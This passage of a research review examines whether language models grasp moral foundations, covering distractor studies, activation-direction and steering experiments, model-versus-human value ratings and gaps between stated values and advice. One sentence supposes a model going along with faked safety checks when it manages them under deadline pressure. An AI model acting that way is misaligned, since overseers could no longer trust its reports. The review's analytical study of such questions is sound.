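In the first experiment, six LLMs and a group of lay people responded to 12 scenarios from published collections. They identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and listed what else they would want to know. A separate group of 590 people then compared pairs of responses without being told to look for AI. No LLM did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four LLMs did significantly better at identifying relevant features.

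Kilov and colleagues argue that such scenarios make morally relevant features easier to identify, because they contain few irrelevant details and use morally loaded words such as "steal" and "lie". For the second experiment, the researchers therefore took 12 unpublished narratives, removed morally loaded language and kept irrelevant details. They also added responses from professional philosophers. This time, three of the six LLMs did significantly worse than lay people at identifying relevant features.

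The scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which turns many paired comparisons into one number for each competitor. They imply that people preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of relevant features to the lay response about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from lay people in the second experiment. None of the models did significantly worse than lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

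Several features of the design make the drop hard to interpret. The new scenarios were unpublished as well as cluttered, so some of the models' earlier success may have come from seeing the old ones in training. The researchers used the best of four to six human responses to each scenario but only the first response from each model. The philosophers scored no higher than the lay people, which could mean that lay people are equally skilled or that the judges could not tell expert from ordinary work. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there were only 12 scenarios.

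Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the annotation studies. Skorski and Landowska's prompt names all five foundations, so the model only has to say whether each one is present. It is harder to notice a betrayal in a long, dull text without being told to look for one, and a ranking based on that prompt does not measure this ability.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used 30 short stories and 30 images that should make no difference to a moral choice. Each was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They put a story before a moral choice set at a later time, then measured how likely the model was to choose the action that follows a common moral rule.

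Unpleasant stories had the largest effect on Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, they lowered its probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 points on average. However, pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones caused an average drop of at most about 10 points in any of the models. Much of Llama 3.2's drop therefore comes from giving a very small model extra text of any kind.

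GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was steadier. The stories did not significantly change its verdicts on everyday situations or on Reddit users' dilemmas, although unpleasant stories made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases. Shaw and colleagues measured choices and verdicts rather than how models label moral content. A direct test of labelling would add an irrelevant story before a tweet and check whether the model still assigns the tweet the same moral foundations.

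### Moral foundations inside the models

Studies of a model's outputs cannot show how it arrives at them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions. The results are the best evidence in this report that models do more than match a few keywords.

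Yu and colleagues began with about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, which a language model had expanded from psychologists' vignettes and human experts had reviewed. They added a similar number about people who break a mere convention. Each layer of a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these numbers over the care scenarios, subtracted the average over the comparison scenarios, and treated the difference as the model's direction for care. They did the same for the other foundations.

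The researchers then tested the directions on comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, keeping only those with a single, confident label. They gave the model each comment without its label and measured how far the model's activations pointed in each direction. If a direction found from short, artificial scenarios also picks out real comments that people labelled with the same foundation, it captures more than the style of the scenarios.

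Labelled comments scored higher on average than the comparison group for every foundation in all seven base models, but not by much. At the layer that worked best, the gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The paper describes the comparison group both as comments without the label and as texts about conventions. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a labelled comment would score higher than a comparison text about 55 per cent of the time at the low end and 69 per cent at the high end, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the separation look somewhat better than it is.

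The base models already had these directions, so the directions came from learning to predict text rather than from later training in how to behave. Later training changed them differently in different models. For example, it made care more distinct in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model.

The researchers next used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features that lined up with care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

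Finally, they tested whether the directions affect what a model does by adding them to its activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell steadily as they added or subtracted more of its direction. Adjusting only the ten best-matching features usually had a larger effect. The same interventions also shifted answers about political views in the way moral foundations theory predicts.

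These results support a weak version of the second premise. Models contain information about the foundations that carries over from invented scenarios to real comments and can influence their answers. Text prediction alone can produce this information.

These results do not show whether the information concerns morality or only the topics that go with it. A direction that tracks suffering would pick out many comments about care, including some that report suffering without judging it. The scenarios about broken conventions control for some differences, and the researchers checked that the sets had similar lengths and that the moral scenarios did not share a negative tone that distinguished them. But breaking a convention, such as keeping one's phone up to date, differs from cruelty in subject as well as in moral weight. Steering shows that researchers can change a model's answers by manipulating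 a direction, but not that the model relies on that direction when it labels a tweet.

A separation of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations is too weak to support Yu and colleagues' claim that the models encode moral concepts in a way that is "isomorphic to human judgment", meaning that the two have the same structure. They also take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several foundations rather than harm alone. But they sorted the scenarios into foundations before looking for the directions, so they were likely to find a difference between the sets on either view.

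### People also rely on cues

A defender of the models can reply that people also fail to meet the standard these tests set. Haidt's own theory holds that people usually come up with reasons for their moral judgements after making them. If so, a person's stated reason for a label may explain its cause no better than a model's does. The annotators in Machidon and colleagues' study often chose different principles, and the philosophers in Kilov and colleagues' study did no better than anyone else.

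Irrelevant surroundings can influence people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute how sound such experiments are. Shaw and colleagues did not give their own stories and scenarios to people, so their study cannot show whether models are more easily distracted than people are.

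The reply succeeds against the claim that a model understands nothing because it sometimes follows a cue, since by that standard nobody would understand morality. It is less successful as a defence of the original argument. Few people would credit an annotator with moral understanding because they scored well at labelling tweets. Most would do so because the annotator keeps promises, feels guilty, argues about hard cases and changes their mind for good reasons. Labels are a small part of the evidence for a person, but when they are the main evidence for a model, it matters more whether cues could have produced them.

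Comparing the mistakes that people and models make could help to settle the question. If both misread a sarcastic tweet, that error is little evidence of a difference between them, but if only the model treats the excuse about yesterday's dog walk as wrongdoing, it may be using the concept differently, even though its overall score is just as high.

### Recognising a value and endorsing it

Some models can identify a moral foundation but appear to give it less weight than people do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares 21 models' ratings of 116 short moral violations with those of a US sample from 2015. The ratings run from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The violations come from the same set of psychologists' vignettes on which GPT-4o mini, when prompted, identified foundations well.

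On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. One of the loyalty vignettes describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A model can recognise this as disloyal and still rate it as barely serious.

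For most developers, larger and more capable models were further from the American average than smaller or older ones. A difference in values is a more natural explanation for this gap than a failure to understand the foundations, because understanding would then have to get worse as models improve. Liberal Americans also put less weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity than conservatives do. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value, but he did not test this. He also cautions that he compared the models with only one human sample and used relatively few questions.

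Endorsement and recognition could still affect each other. A model that gives loyalty little weight might also be less likely to label it, which would fit the missed loyalty labels in the July study. The August results make this doubtful, since Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to miss very little loyalty in that study. Researchers could test this by having the same models label loyalty and rate how wrong violations of it are, then checking whether the models that rate violations as least wrong also miss loyalty most often.

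### From stated values to behaviour

A model's stated values may not match its judgements of concrete cases. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract values and a set of 68 concrete violations. Each model was reasonably consistent within each test, but its abstract values conflicted with its ratings of the concrete cases, whereas people's answers are usually consistent across the two tests. This is evidence that a model's values and judgements can conflict, but both models are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

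Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether questionnaire scores predict what 17 models do in more realistic tasks. To test morality, they compared each model's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with its advice to people facing dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the advice favoured the relevant moral foundation, such as authority. If a model's answers revealed values that guide its behaviour, models with high scores for authority should more often advise people to respect authority.

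Models' questionnaire scores did not reliably predict their advice. Across models, the correlations between the two were negative or only weakly positive. The study found similar results for sexism and racism, where some models with the least prejudiced answers showed the most bias in reference letters or housing recommendations.

When Jung and colleagues rephrased the questionnaire items, most models changed their answers about as often as people did, which suggests the answers were not simply random. But many models also gave different answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive opinions may trigger safeguards that ordinary requests do not, and that a fixed scale is a poor match for how people use these systems. They used only one practical task for each subject, and a correlation across so few models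 is imprecise.

A model may also fail to follow its own advice. One that tells someone to report faked safety checks may behave differently when it is managing the checks itself and has been told to finish on time. None of these studies examines whether models that label moral content more accurately give better advice or act better. Even a very accurate labeller could help someone write more persuasive propaganda.

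### Testing for moral competence

Researchers need tests in which the right answer depends on the morally relevant considerations and relying on a cue would give the wrong one. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to make apparent competence fail, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgements. Some newer benchmarks, such as *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), aim to examine the reasoning as well as the verdict.

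An adversarial test for moral content could use texts in which the usual words mislead. "Fair weather, so the night shift starts early" uses "fair" in a sense unrelated to fairness. "We carried you for ten years and you left for the first better offer. Thanks" condemns disloyalty without naming it. A confirmatory test could change one morally relevant detail and check whether the label changes too. The second text would no longer condemn anyone if it read "We trained you for ten years and you left for a better offer. We're so proud". A model that relied on the topic of leaving a group would mark loyalty in both versions.

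Labelling such pairs well would be much stronger evidence that a model grasps the concepts than a high rank on the existing corpora. It would not show good judgement, because real decisions involve many considerations at once, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating these systems as human, explains that these include non-moral and morally irrelevant considerations. To judge Jenna, a model would have to weigh friendship against safety, find out how dangerous the faked checks were, and ignore whether the boss was pleasant.

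Haas and colleagues also point to moral pluralism, meaning that people who use the same system hold different but reasonable moral views. A test of judgement therefore cannot treat one group's majority as the only correct answer. It could instead check whether a model recognises the range of defensible answers and gives reasons that people who hold each view would accept as their own. The existing corpora are of little use for this because their annotators were so alike.

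Whether success on all these tests would amount to moral understanding depends partly on what the term means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* separates competence from moral agency and moral status, and notes that some uses of "moral competence" require motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The review concludes that current LLMs lack moral competence in this strong sense. A better labelling score would not persuade someone who uses the term this way, but tests of this kind could persuade someone who means only the reliable use of moral concepts for the right reasons.
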